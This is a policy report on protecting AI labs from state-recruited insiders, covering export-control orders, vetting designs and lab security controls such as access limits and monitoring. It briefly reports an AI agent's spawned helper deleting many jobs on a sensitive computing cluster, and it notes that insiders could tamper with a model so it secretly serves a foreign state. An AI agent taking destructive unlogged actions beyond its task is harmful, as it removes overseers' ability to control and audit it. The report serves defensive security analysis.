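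On 26 June, a second letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

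Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no source code or technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce has often sent companies private letters requiring licences, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not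 need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The strongest objections are about people who only use a model and never see its weights. Giving an employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. A future order limited to employees who handle weights would therefore be easier to defend in court than the one that cut off Anthropic's customers. The lab could obey it without breaking the ban on citizenship discrimination, which doesn't protect the people the order would exclude. The June order shows that the government can abruptly force a lab to sort its staff by nationality, which the lab could not safely do on its own.

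### How much does nationality tell a lab?

Excluding foreign researchers would shrink American labs drastically, because most leading AI researchers in the United States grew up or studied abroad. According to Just Security, the share of authors at top AI conferences with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2024. Even Lyons, who wants much tougher action against Chinese espionage, told senators to target the Chinese party-state rather than Chinese people, whose talent he considers one of America's main advantages.

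Nationality is also a poor way to identify recruits. If 1,500 of the imaginary lab's 5,000 staff came from China, and so did four of its five recruits, each Chinese employee would have only a one in 375 chance of being a recruit, even though those numbers assume that China recruits heavily among its own nationals. That is less than half the chance for someone flagged by the favourable version of the criminal and financial check. Excluding all 1,500 would keep out four recruits and 1,496 innocent people, and the lab would still employ the fifth recruit.

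The Justice Department's case against Gang Chen, part of its China Initiative, shows how suspicion based on foreign ties can go wrong. Federal agents arrested Chen, an American citizen and mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department when he applied for a grant. They dropped the charges a year later, after energy officials indicated that he had not been required to disclose the affiliations.

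Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was a Canadian citizen who had grown up in China. Prosecutors charged him in 2020 with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law can't fund certain joint work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him because the evidence did not show that he meant to deceive NASA. The university had already fired him but later gave him his job back.

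Prosecutors did not charge either man with stealing secrets or spying. They had evidence that both men had real ties to Chinese institutions, so asking about ties instead of nationality would not have been enough to protect the men. The disputes were about what they had to disclose and whether they had lied. A lab can avoid some of these disputes by stating exactly which jobs, payments and affiliations employees must report, and by letting them correct an incomplete answer before treating it as a lie. The jury that convicted Charles Lieber heard much stronger evidence that he had knowingly lied about his Chinese income. A nationality screen would not have flagged him, because he is an American with no Chinese background.

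### Judging contacts and conduct

One model is Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covers foreign companies that are allowed to receive American military technology and employ people of other nationalities. Under this rule, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. The company can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a continuing salary. An employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

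A Californian lab can use section 126.18's questions, but the section doesn't let it skip an export licence for its own Chinese employees. The lab would also have to narrow the questions, because the rule counts continuing contact with a restricted country's nationals, which could include an engineer's weekly call to their mother in China. Applied that broadly, the test would flag almost everyone with family in China and would in effect be a nationality test.

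Secret paid work is a much better sign. Suppose two of the five recruits at the imaginary lab and eight honest employees were hiding a paid job abroad. If the lab found all ten, each would have a 20 percent chance of being a recruit. The lab could also dismiss any of them for breaking its rules on outside work, without deciding whether they were spies. But people can disclose only work they have already taken on, so a lab has to keep asking after hiring them.

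## Could government vetting close the gap?

Government vetting could keep out a recruit whom American agencies already suspect, if they are willing to act on what they know. It would help much less against a recruit they have never noticed, and a single check at hiring would not catch an engineer who is recruited after that. The US government offered AI companies help with vetting in June 2026, but no agency is publicly known to have vetted a lab's employee since then.

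### The offer in the June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Section 4(c) gives the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" assisting with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

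This wording does not require anyone to vet employees. A company can decline, and the agencies could carry out the order by giving only threat briefings. The memorandum also does not specify which employees the agencies would vet, which files they would search or what they would tell the lab.

Section 4(c) doesn't name the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States and holds the investigative files most likely to help. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI's director, among others, so the bureau could still take part. The Pentagon would bring its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations. The NSA is better placed to intercept a handler's message abroad than to investigate an applicant in California.

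A presidential memorandum can't override a statute. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency generally needs a citizen's or permanent resident's written consent, or one of the act's exceptions, to share its records about that person with an outsider. A lab would probably have to ask applicants for that consent, which would warn a recruit that a government check was coming.

### Since the deadline

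The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. A few days earlier, Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord mostly covers measures that companies carry out themselves, rather than the help agencies could give them, which is the subject of section 4(c).

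Demand for vetting help probably grew later that month. Carter's *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company* (2026) describes the arrest of a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since 2025, after a recording device was found in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, and officials had not said whether he was acting alone, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

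The closest thing to a progress report is the NSA's statement on 8 December that it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The quoted remarks do not mention vetting, and the agency seems to have been answering critics more than announcing a programme. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) links the statement to reports that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that labs had paused work in the field under pressure from the agency.

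Some vetting may have begun in secret. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and a lab sending names to an intelligence agency would have its own reasons not to disclose it. Officials have also said little about related programmes. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary scheme for testing AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

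### A recommendation without the evidence

A Just Security article proposed in July that the government keep any sensitive counterintelligence information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. The article doesn't set out a full procedure, but the main steps are fairly clear. The lab would choose the employees whose access justified a check and send the government their names and identifying details. Agencies would search their files and advise the lab to grant, limit or refuse access, and the lab would then decide.

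The check would be one part of a technology control plan, the written procedures that companies in export-controlled industries use to decide who can access which technology. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government lists of restricted people, so the agencies could focus on a small number of names.

A shorter list could also make each flag more likely to point to a real recruit. Suppose 200 of the imaginary lab's 5,000 staff can move model weights, and three of the lab's five recruits are among them because a foreign state wants recruits in those jobs. Each of the 200 then has a 1.5 percent chance of being a recruit. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises that to about 8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the lab checks everyone. If the recruits are spread evenly across the staff, the shorter list saves work but doesn't improve the odds.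 Either way, it leaves out the many people who know valuable training methods but can't move the weights.

California's law on investigative reports would probably not apply to an agency that answered requests for free. Just Security also suggests that Congress override only the procedural parts of such state laws, and only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

### Checks by the employer

Lyons wants Congress to pass a law that would let technology companies check their employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence" and would override conflicting state laws. Defence officials normally use that phrase about companies, such as a contractor with a foreign parent, but Lyons applies it to people.

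Under Lyons's proposal, the lab's own staff or a firm it hired would search for applicants' foreign ties, and the lab would read the report and decide. It would not need to submit a name to anyone. Lyons thinks applicants should not see the result. He doesn't propose opening government files to employers, so the new authority would make the checks more secret without giving the lab anything new to search.

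Large labs increasingly have people who could do this work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 employees for counterintelligence between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. A start-up would usually have to pay an outside firm for it.

Two of Lyons's other proposals would do more to close the gap. One is a public registry, run by the Commerce Department, in which organisations operating in the United States would have to disclose material support from countries of concern. A lab could use it to look up an applicant's last employer. The registry would also cover talent-programme membership among those organisations' officers and key employees, but an engineer who had never worked for one of them would not appear in it.

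The other proposal would make it a crime to knowingly accept money from talent programmes and other bodies that the government had formally designated as economic-espionage organisations. Lyons says this would give companies grounds to dismiss an employee without proving that the person stole anything. A lab can already dismiss someone for breaking its rules on outside work, but the new law might deter people who are willing to risk their jobs but not prosecution. The law would also give the FBI a reason to investigate before any files were stolen.

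### A standing compact

Feith asked Congress for a lasting security agreement between the government and the leading labs. The government would share classified threat intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and coordinate quickly after an incident. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, outside suppliers and incident response.

Feith doesn't say what vetting support would involve, so his compact could include Just Security's recommendation. The main difference is that agencies and labs would share information with each other for as long as the agreement lasted, not only when someone applied for a job. An agency that learned of a new recruiting method could warn every lab at once, and a lab that noticed a strange approach to an engineer could ask officials whether they recognised the person behind it.

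Feith suggests a lighter version for smaller companies, with a designated counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and guidance on insider threats. These companies would face stricter duties only if they received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. He argues against turning every promising start-up into a classified defence contractor.

### Full clearances

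Defence contractors already work under the most demanding design, the National Industrial Security Program (32 CFR part 117). A lab can enter the program only if it needs access to classified information and a government agency or cleared contractor sponsors it. Officials then examine the lab's foreign owners and influences, and its senior managers need clearances.

Once the company has its clearance, it can put forward employees who need classified access. It must keep their number to a minimum and must not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Federal investigators look into each person, and officials decide who is eligible. The company then decides whether an eligible employee needs to see a particular secret. It must also run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious contacts to the government.

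A lab would have difficulty protecting its own weights this way, because the government can generally classify information only if it owns or controls the information, or if the information was produced by or for the government. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers don't easily meet those conditions. Congress could create a similar scheme for private AI secrets, but some labs might resist it. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, says some labs may not want the oversight that traditional defence companies accept.

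| Design | Who submits a name | Who searches | What comes back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government recommendation (Just Security) | The lab | Agencies, in their own files | Advice on access, without the sensitive evidence | The lab |
| Employer's own checks (Lyons) | Nobody; the name stays with the lab | The lab or a firm it hires | A report that the applicant need not see | The lab |
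| Standing compact (Feith) | Not specified; either side could raise one | Agencies, while the lab monitors its own systems | Threat intelligence and vetting support | Not specified; presumably the lab |
| Industrial security clearance | A sponsored company, for classified work | Federal investigators | A finding of eligibility, or a refusal with reasons | The government on eligibility, the company on need |

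### Evidence the employee cannot see

An engineer who loses access because of a secret file can't correct mistakes in it. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who managed a company with US Navy contracts, lost his clearance in 1953, partly because of informants he never had a chance to question. He lost his job and ended up as a draughtsman at about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Pentagon to revoke his clearance without letting him question those informants.

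President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that still governs contractors' clearances. The government must give a rejected employee a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits, and usually a chance to reply at a hearing. Officials can still withhold some evidence, so the employee may have to answer an accusation without knowing who made it.

The proposals for AI labs offer less recourse. Just Security doesn't explain how an employee could contest a recommendation, and Lyons would withhold the entire assessment from the applicant. The White House memorandum expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

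The government could reduce this unfairness without exposing its sources. It could give the employee an unclassified summary, or let a cleared lawyer who had not worked on the case read the file and argue the employee's side. Britain uses such lawyers, known as special advocates, in some national-security hearings. The lab could also move the employee to other work while someone reviewed the warning. That is milder than dismissal, though a researcher who can't use the newest models may have little useful work to do.

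The lab also needs a way to contest the evidence. An engineer who thought the decision was really based on national origin could sue, and the lab would have to defend it without ever having read the file behind it. The national-security exception in Title VII might not help, because no statute or order would have required the lab to follow the government's advice. A lab might therefore prefer a binding government decision to a recommendation, even though it would lose control over its hiring.

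### Staff who cannot get a clearance

Clearances normally go only to citizens. The industrial security rules allow a "limited access authorization" for a non-citizen with rare skills that a project urgently needs, but it doesn't cover top-secret information, and officials rarely grant it.

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April for a faster path to citizenship for foreign staff, according to Slashdot. That would let more of them apply for government vetting, but they would still have to wait for citizenship and then for the investigation.

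Just Security's recommendation and Feith's compact don't depend on citizenship, which is a strong argument for them. They could also help protect foreign staff from a general ban, which a lab could more easily resist if it could show that agencies had checked particular people. Just Security, citing The Information, says administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from the labs' most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. After the arrest in October, OpenAI employees discussed whether the administration would press the company not to hire foreign nationals.

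But officials could also turn individual checks into a ban. If an agency advised against every applicant with parents in China, the lab would in effect be excluding people by nationality, and this would be hard to prove because the files are secret. Publishing the number of refusals by country would at least reveal the pattern.

### Mistakes, pressure and favours

The agencies that might vet a lab's staff also have other dealings with the lab. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, cover the dispute that the NSA responded to in December. VandeHei likens the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime", but the NSA denies that it is slowing down technology. Even if the NSA is right about the danger to encryption, a lab that depended on it to approve new hires might find it harder to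 refuse the agency's other requests.

Companies in disputes with the government could also get less help from it. In section 3(b) of the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policies on AI for national security. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Officials can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as "threat intelligence sharing". A lab in a dispute over military contracts might therefore get warnings about spies only under a temporary exception.

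A lab's staff can become part of such a dispute. In March the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on employees with ties to China was among the concerns behind the Defense Department's conflict with the company. The concern may have been sincere, but a lab that sent the Pentagon a list of employees and their foreign contacts would be giving it information it could use against the lab in a later dispute.

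These are good reasons to separate vetting from buying and regulating AI. One office could run the checks for every lab on the same terms, with a time limit for answers and an inspector general who could examine refusals. Without a time limit, a researcher might wait six months for approval and then take a job with a competitor. Section 4(c) includes none of these protections, and asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

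### The danger of trusting a pass

A lab that knows the government has checked its staff may watch them less carefully. Suppose monitoring gives the imaginary lab a 50 percent chance of catching each recruit who gets in. Without government vetting, the lab would catch 2.5 of the five on average.

Now suppose the agencies identify one recruit before hiring and the other four pass. If managers relax and the chance of catching each of those four falls to 30 percent, the lab will catch an average of 1.2 of them. With the one the agencies stopped, the total is 2.2, slightly worse than with no vetting. Vetting helps only if the lab's chance of catching each remaining recruit stays above 37.5 percent.

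The comparison understates the value of vetting a little, because vetting can stop a recruit before they are hired, while monitoring may catch them only after they have taken files. Still, the lab can avoid most of the danger by treating a pass from the agencies as meaning only that they found nothing, and by keeping the same controls on everyone with the same access.

### Three recruits

Three recruits at the imaginary lab all have clean records. An informant in a foreign intelligence service has given the FBI the first recruit's name. The second trained with a foreign service for years but has never met an officer whom American intelligence was watching. The third was honest when hired but agreed two years later to help a foreign state.

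| Design | Known to the agencies | Unknown to the agencies | Recruited two years after hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government recommendation | Probably stopped, if the agency will risk its source | Passes | Passes at hiring; a repeat check helps only if the agencies have since learned something |
| Employer's own checks | Missed, unless the foreign tie is public | Missed, unless the foreign tie is public | Missed, unless a repeat search finds a new public tie |
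| Standing compact | Probably stopped, if the agency knows where the person works and will share | Missed by name; the lab's monitoring may expose the theft | Some chance, especially if the employee reports the first approach |
| Industrial security clearance | Probably refused, if eligible to apply | Likely to pass, though interviews may raise doubts | Some chance through continuous vetting and contact reports |

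A government recommendation helps most when an informant has already reported the recruit. Once the lab submits the applicant's name, the agency can match it to the informant's report and advise the lab to refuse access. Under a compact without routine name checks, the FBI would first have to find out that the suspect had applied to an AI lab.

An agency that wanted to keep secret what it knew about an applicant would have to decide whether to give the lab a misleading "no objection". If labs learned that officials sometimes did this, they could no longer trust any favourable answer. A better rule would let the agency delay its answer or ask the lab to limit the person's access without explaining why. The agency would have to do the same to some innocent applicants so that a delay did not identify someone as a suspect.

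Lyons's design would probably miss this recruit, because the lab would never see the informant's report. It might do better than the agencies at catching the unknown recruit if that person had a company or a paid university post abroad, since the lab would at least be looking for one. A clearance investigation would look more deeply, but Ana Montes passed government vetting.

Only later checks could help catch a recruit who turns after two years. Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing in November that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The lab could resubmit names every year, or an agency could keep the list and alert the lab when it learned something new. The second method would be faster, but it would give an intelligence agency a permanent register of AI researchers,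 many of them American citizens.

Repeat searches of public sources also pick up a lot of innocent activity. The month before his arrest, the OpenAI engineer said in an Arabic podcast that he and other Saudis in Silicon Valley had formed a group to advise Saudi organisations, including the kingdom's social insurance agency. A search in Arabic could have found the interview, and the lab could reasonably have asked him about it. But advising such an agency is very different from spying, and many immigrants help institutions in their home countries.

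A compact would be most useful at the moment of recruitment, when the engineer may still be undecided or frightened. Feith wants companies that receive a suspicious foreign approach to know whom to call. Lyons would go further by offering protection instead of prosecution to Chinese researchers who report coercion and cooperate. An engineer whose parents had been threatened would need to believe that promise before coming forward, and would be less likely to believe it if the last colleague who mentioned a foreign contact had lost access the next day.

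## What do AI labs do now, and what finds a recruit who passed the checks?

A lab is most likely to find a recruit who passed its hiring checks by noticing what that person does with its files, or by being told by someone outside the lab. Leading labs restrict access to model weights and monitor their networks, whatever an employee's background. But Anthropic, which has described its security in some detail, does not claim that its measures would stop an insider working for a state.

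### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, keeps central logs and sets decoys for intruders. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

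Anthropic chose these measures to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders". It left sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders out of scope. It defines basic insiders as those without access to systems that process the weights, and sophisticated insiders as those who have such access or can request it. The distinction depends on an employee's position more than their skill. The standard therefore leaves out the people with the best opportunity to steal the weights, even if they have no link to a state.

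Anthropic widened this exclusion the same month it introduced the safeguards. Its earlier policy had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The two-person rule applies to the employees the exclusion now covers, so the weights still have some protection from them, but Anthropic does not promise that its safeguards would be enough.

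Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope in August 2026, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic listed ten controls on its model weights, including hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts and alerts for unusual activity, but withheld its caveats on six of them from the public version. It said no leading developer, itself included, could yet protect against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. It also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it closes other routes, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers.

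Anthropic's table of its 2025 security measures does not list background checks on its own staff. Anthropic probably runs them anyway, because it is certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard whose controls include pre-employment screening. A company can meet that standard with ordinary checks on identity, employment and convictions, so the certification is not evidence that Anthropic looks into foreign ties.

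In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for several internal clearance levels and an insider-threat programme that would reward staff for reporting risks. The clearance levels would also determine who could see its training techniques. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets a goal that by 1 January 2027 the company will keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)".

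Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can do the work of large research teams, developers across the industry be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use AI to do much more catastrophic harm. The controls would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless other developers follow them too.

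### Other labs and outside assessments

Several labs and outside experts measure security against five levels that RAND defined in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' highest-priority operations. A state-recruited insider can belong to any of these three levels, depending on how much the state helps.

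Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in its safety framework. The September 2025 version recommends level 3 security once AI substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 once AI can fully automate a research team's work. These are goals for particular models, so they don't show how Google vets its staff today. xAI's 2025 framework sets the lower goal of stopping a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

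OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights, and that it restricted outgoing network traffic. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI and Google had tightened their staff screening because of worries about Chinese espionage. In 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had also limited which employees could work on or discuss some sensitive projects. Its reports relied partly on unnamed people and didn't give the full list of checks.

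Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project to help labs reach RAND's highest security level. In a conference talk, *Security* (2025), Thiergart estimated that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. That was a personal judgement, and it is now a year and a half old. More recently, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) described the industry's adoption of RAND's recommendations as incomplete.

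The clearest public evidence of a gap concerns contractors. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access for several weeks before an outside tip reached Anthropic in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the route the same day, and nobody took any model weights. Nobody has publicly suggested that these contractors worked for a state. But only the labelling companies had vetted their roughly 50,000 workers, so even a lab that checks its own staff carefully depends on its suppliers to check theirs.

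### What the published standards require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. It also calls for training staff to recognise and report insider threats, though a company may substitute other measures that protect the weights equally well.

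Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code does not define a background check, so a signatory could probably comply by searching for convictions and confirming past jobs. Those checks would be unlikely to catch a state-recruited insider with a clean history.

The SL5 Task Force has proposed vetting that is much closer to a government clearance. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, according to how close it brings someone to the most important models. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for government clearances, and the lab would check the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use.

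| Sensitivity level | Vetting | Repeat screening | Obligations while employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary corporate access) and 2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Every 18 months at level 1 | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper checks | Between the two extremes | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Between the two extremes | Also give notice of travel; accept the two-person rule |
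| 5 (custodians of the weights) | As level 4 | Every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Even at the lowest level, repeat screening would be far more frequent than at nuclear plants, which allow three or five years between screenings. It would also include questions about foreign contacts and second jobs, which criminal and credit checks do not cover. But Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has inherent limits, and they list as an open question whether a lab can reach level 5 without the government's help. They are also unsure how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, and how much monitoring the laws of California and Illinois would allow.

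The standard is a first draft, and the Task Force wants labs to be able to meet it by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but the Task Force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement doesn't show that either lab already vets people this way.

### Giving fewer people access

Limiting access protects a lab against both planted agents and employees who turn later, because it works without identifying them. Suppose only 200 of the imaginary lab's 5,000 staff can reach the weights. If its five recruits were spread at random among the staff, an average of 0.2 of them would be in that group. A foreign state would try to target people with access, but it would have far fewer people to approach, and the lab would have fewer to watch.

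The Twitter case is good evidence for limiting access. Narrower access to users' private details might have stopped Ahmad Abouammo even if no one had suspected a Saudi connection. It would have been less useful against Linwei Ding, whose job at Google required access to much of what he took.

Anthropic has tried to eliminate permanent access. Its 2023 statement, *Frontier Model Security*, recommends that nobody have permanent access to the most critical systems and that everyone have to ask a colleague for temporary access. In its 2024 plans, the company also wanted research tools that would let people run experiments without touching the weights directly.

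These controls would slow researchers down. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. Every program would have to pass testing and receive a digital signature before it could run there. Someone who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon might manage only one, although the draft allows freer experiments elsewhere on the protected network.

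Restricting access to training methods disrupts a lab's work more, because researchers improve those methods by talking to one another. A lab can divide the knowledge among teams, as OpenAI reportedly has, but two teams may then spend months solving the same problem. Staff may also resent being shut out of work they used to discuss.

### Requiring a second person

With a two-person rule, a planted, bribed or coerced employee can't do the most dangerous things alone. If three of the 200 people with access to the weights are recruits, and the lab picks the second person at random, the chance that one recruit's request goes to another recruit for approval is 2 in 199, or about 1 percent. A foreign state would usually have to place or recruit two people instead of one, which doubles its chances of being noticed.

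An honest approver helps only if they understand the request well enough to question it. Employees who approve twenty routine requests a day may stop reading them, and people like to do favours for colleagues, as when one of Ding's colleagues scanned his badge for him. The SL5 draft therefore requires one of its most thoroughly vetted custodians to take part in any operation on the weights. It also includes advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to consider rotating the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

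The same rule can protect a model from sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an insider might tamper with a model so that it secretly serves a foreign state, which could gain more from this than from a stolen copy. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. To limit delays, it uses Claude to help review routine changes.

The two-person rule probably damages trust less than any of the other measures. It applies to everyone with the same access, so no one has to feel accused because of a foreign passport. The main drawbacks are waiting for approval and needing enough qualified people on call, especially in an emergency at night.

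### Limiting and recording large copies

Weights are unusually easy to protect from bulk copying because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the lab lets only one megabyte a second leave the secure system, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing data preliminary and said it expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected.

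This limit works whether the thief is a planted agent, a later recruit or a hacker using an employee's account. It offers much less protection for a training method that fits on a few pages. For smaller files, a lab has to rely on its records of who opened and copied them.

The prosecutions provide better evidence for monitoring than for any other measure here. Google's monitoring caught both Ghandali sisters, and General Electric's monitoring caught Xiaoqing Zheng. But GE was watching Zheng closely only because of an FBI tip, and Google recognised most of Ding's uploads only after an outsider's warning. A lab needs people or software to review its logs, and a quick way to search old logs when a tip arrives.

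Monitoring has an advantage over a credit check because its alarms concern the theft itself. Suppose software at the imaginary lab flags four of the five recruits in a year, along with 1 percent of the honest staff. Each of the roughly 54 people flagged has a 7 percent chance of being a recruit, more than ten times the figure for the favourable version of the criminal and financial check. An investigator can then look at which files each person copied and ask why, whereas a large debt provides no similar evidence to examine.

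Labs also have to monitor the AI systems their staff use. Just Security recommends recording what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a stored file. In 2026, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. One of the helpers the agent created deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out from the damage. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it, according to ai.rud.is, and in August its monitoring still did not cover every employee.

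The strictest way to control copying is to isolate the network from the outside world. The SL5 draft requires this and would also make labs move large files between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training one model across several distant data centres might then be impossible. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments.

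Heavy monitoring can also damage trust. In the example above, about 50 honest people a year would face questions about their work. The lab can limit the damage by telling staff what it records, restricting who can read the logs and asking about an unusual download before accusing anyone. Some security programmes also check personnel records, because quarrels and resentment often precede certain insider crimes. Checking these records is more intrusive and, like behavioural observation at nuclear plants, less likely to reveal a calm recruit who gets on well with colleagues.

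### Declaring outside work and foreign travel

Rules on declaring outside work are aimed mainly at talent programmes, second salaries and invitations to speak abroad. If staff also report trips in advance, a lab can warn them before they go. Labs could copy the rules for Americans with security clearances, who have had to report personal foreign trips and many foreign contacts since June 2017, according to the National Law Review.

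The known cases suggest that declarations alone catch few people. Zheng's declaration was incomplete, the GE Aviation engineer made none, and Ding lied when Google asked him. Declarations are most useful when the lab checks them promptly. They also give honest engineers a reason to ask for advice before accepting a paid talk.

The burden of reporting foreign contacts would fall mostly on immigrants, who travel home and talk to family abroad far more than their colleagues do. A lab that asked them to report every foreign contact would collect thousands of entries about parents and old classmates, and could easily miss the few important ones. It would do better to ask everyone about paid work, offers of money, and strangers who want technical details. The SL5 draft requires only people at level 3 and above to report foreign contacts, which exempts most of the staff.

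### A safe way to report an approach

A confidential way to report recruitment attempts is the measure best suited to coercion. Someone whose family a foreign state has threatened may have no criminal record or debt, and may not yet have copied anything that would appear in the logs. Confidential reporting can also help someone who did a small favour, then realised it was the start of something worse.

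The GE Aviation engineer whose help led to Yanjun Xu's arrest is the best example of what a lab could gain from a recruit who cooperates. But the FBI had to find him first, so it is unknown whether he would have come forward earlier if he had known he would be treated leniently.

A policy Anthropic published in March 2026 could serve as a template for reporting foreign pressure. It protects employees from retaliation when they report possible breaches of the company's safety rules, and lets them make informal inquiries first. An engineer under foreign pressure would also need to talk informally first, preferably with someone outside their chain of command who knows whom to call at the FBI.

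Running such a service costs far less than an isolated network, and it builds trust if the lab keeps its word. Deciding what to do about the engineer's access is difficult. The lab may have to move them away from the weights for a while, but it could keep their pay and seniority unchanged and tell colleagues only that they are working on another project.
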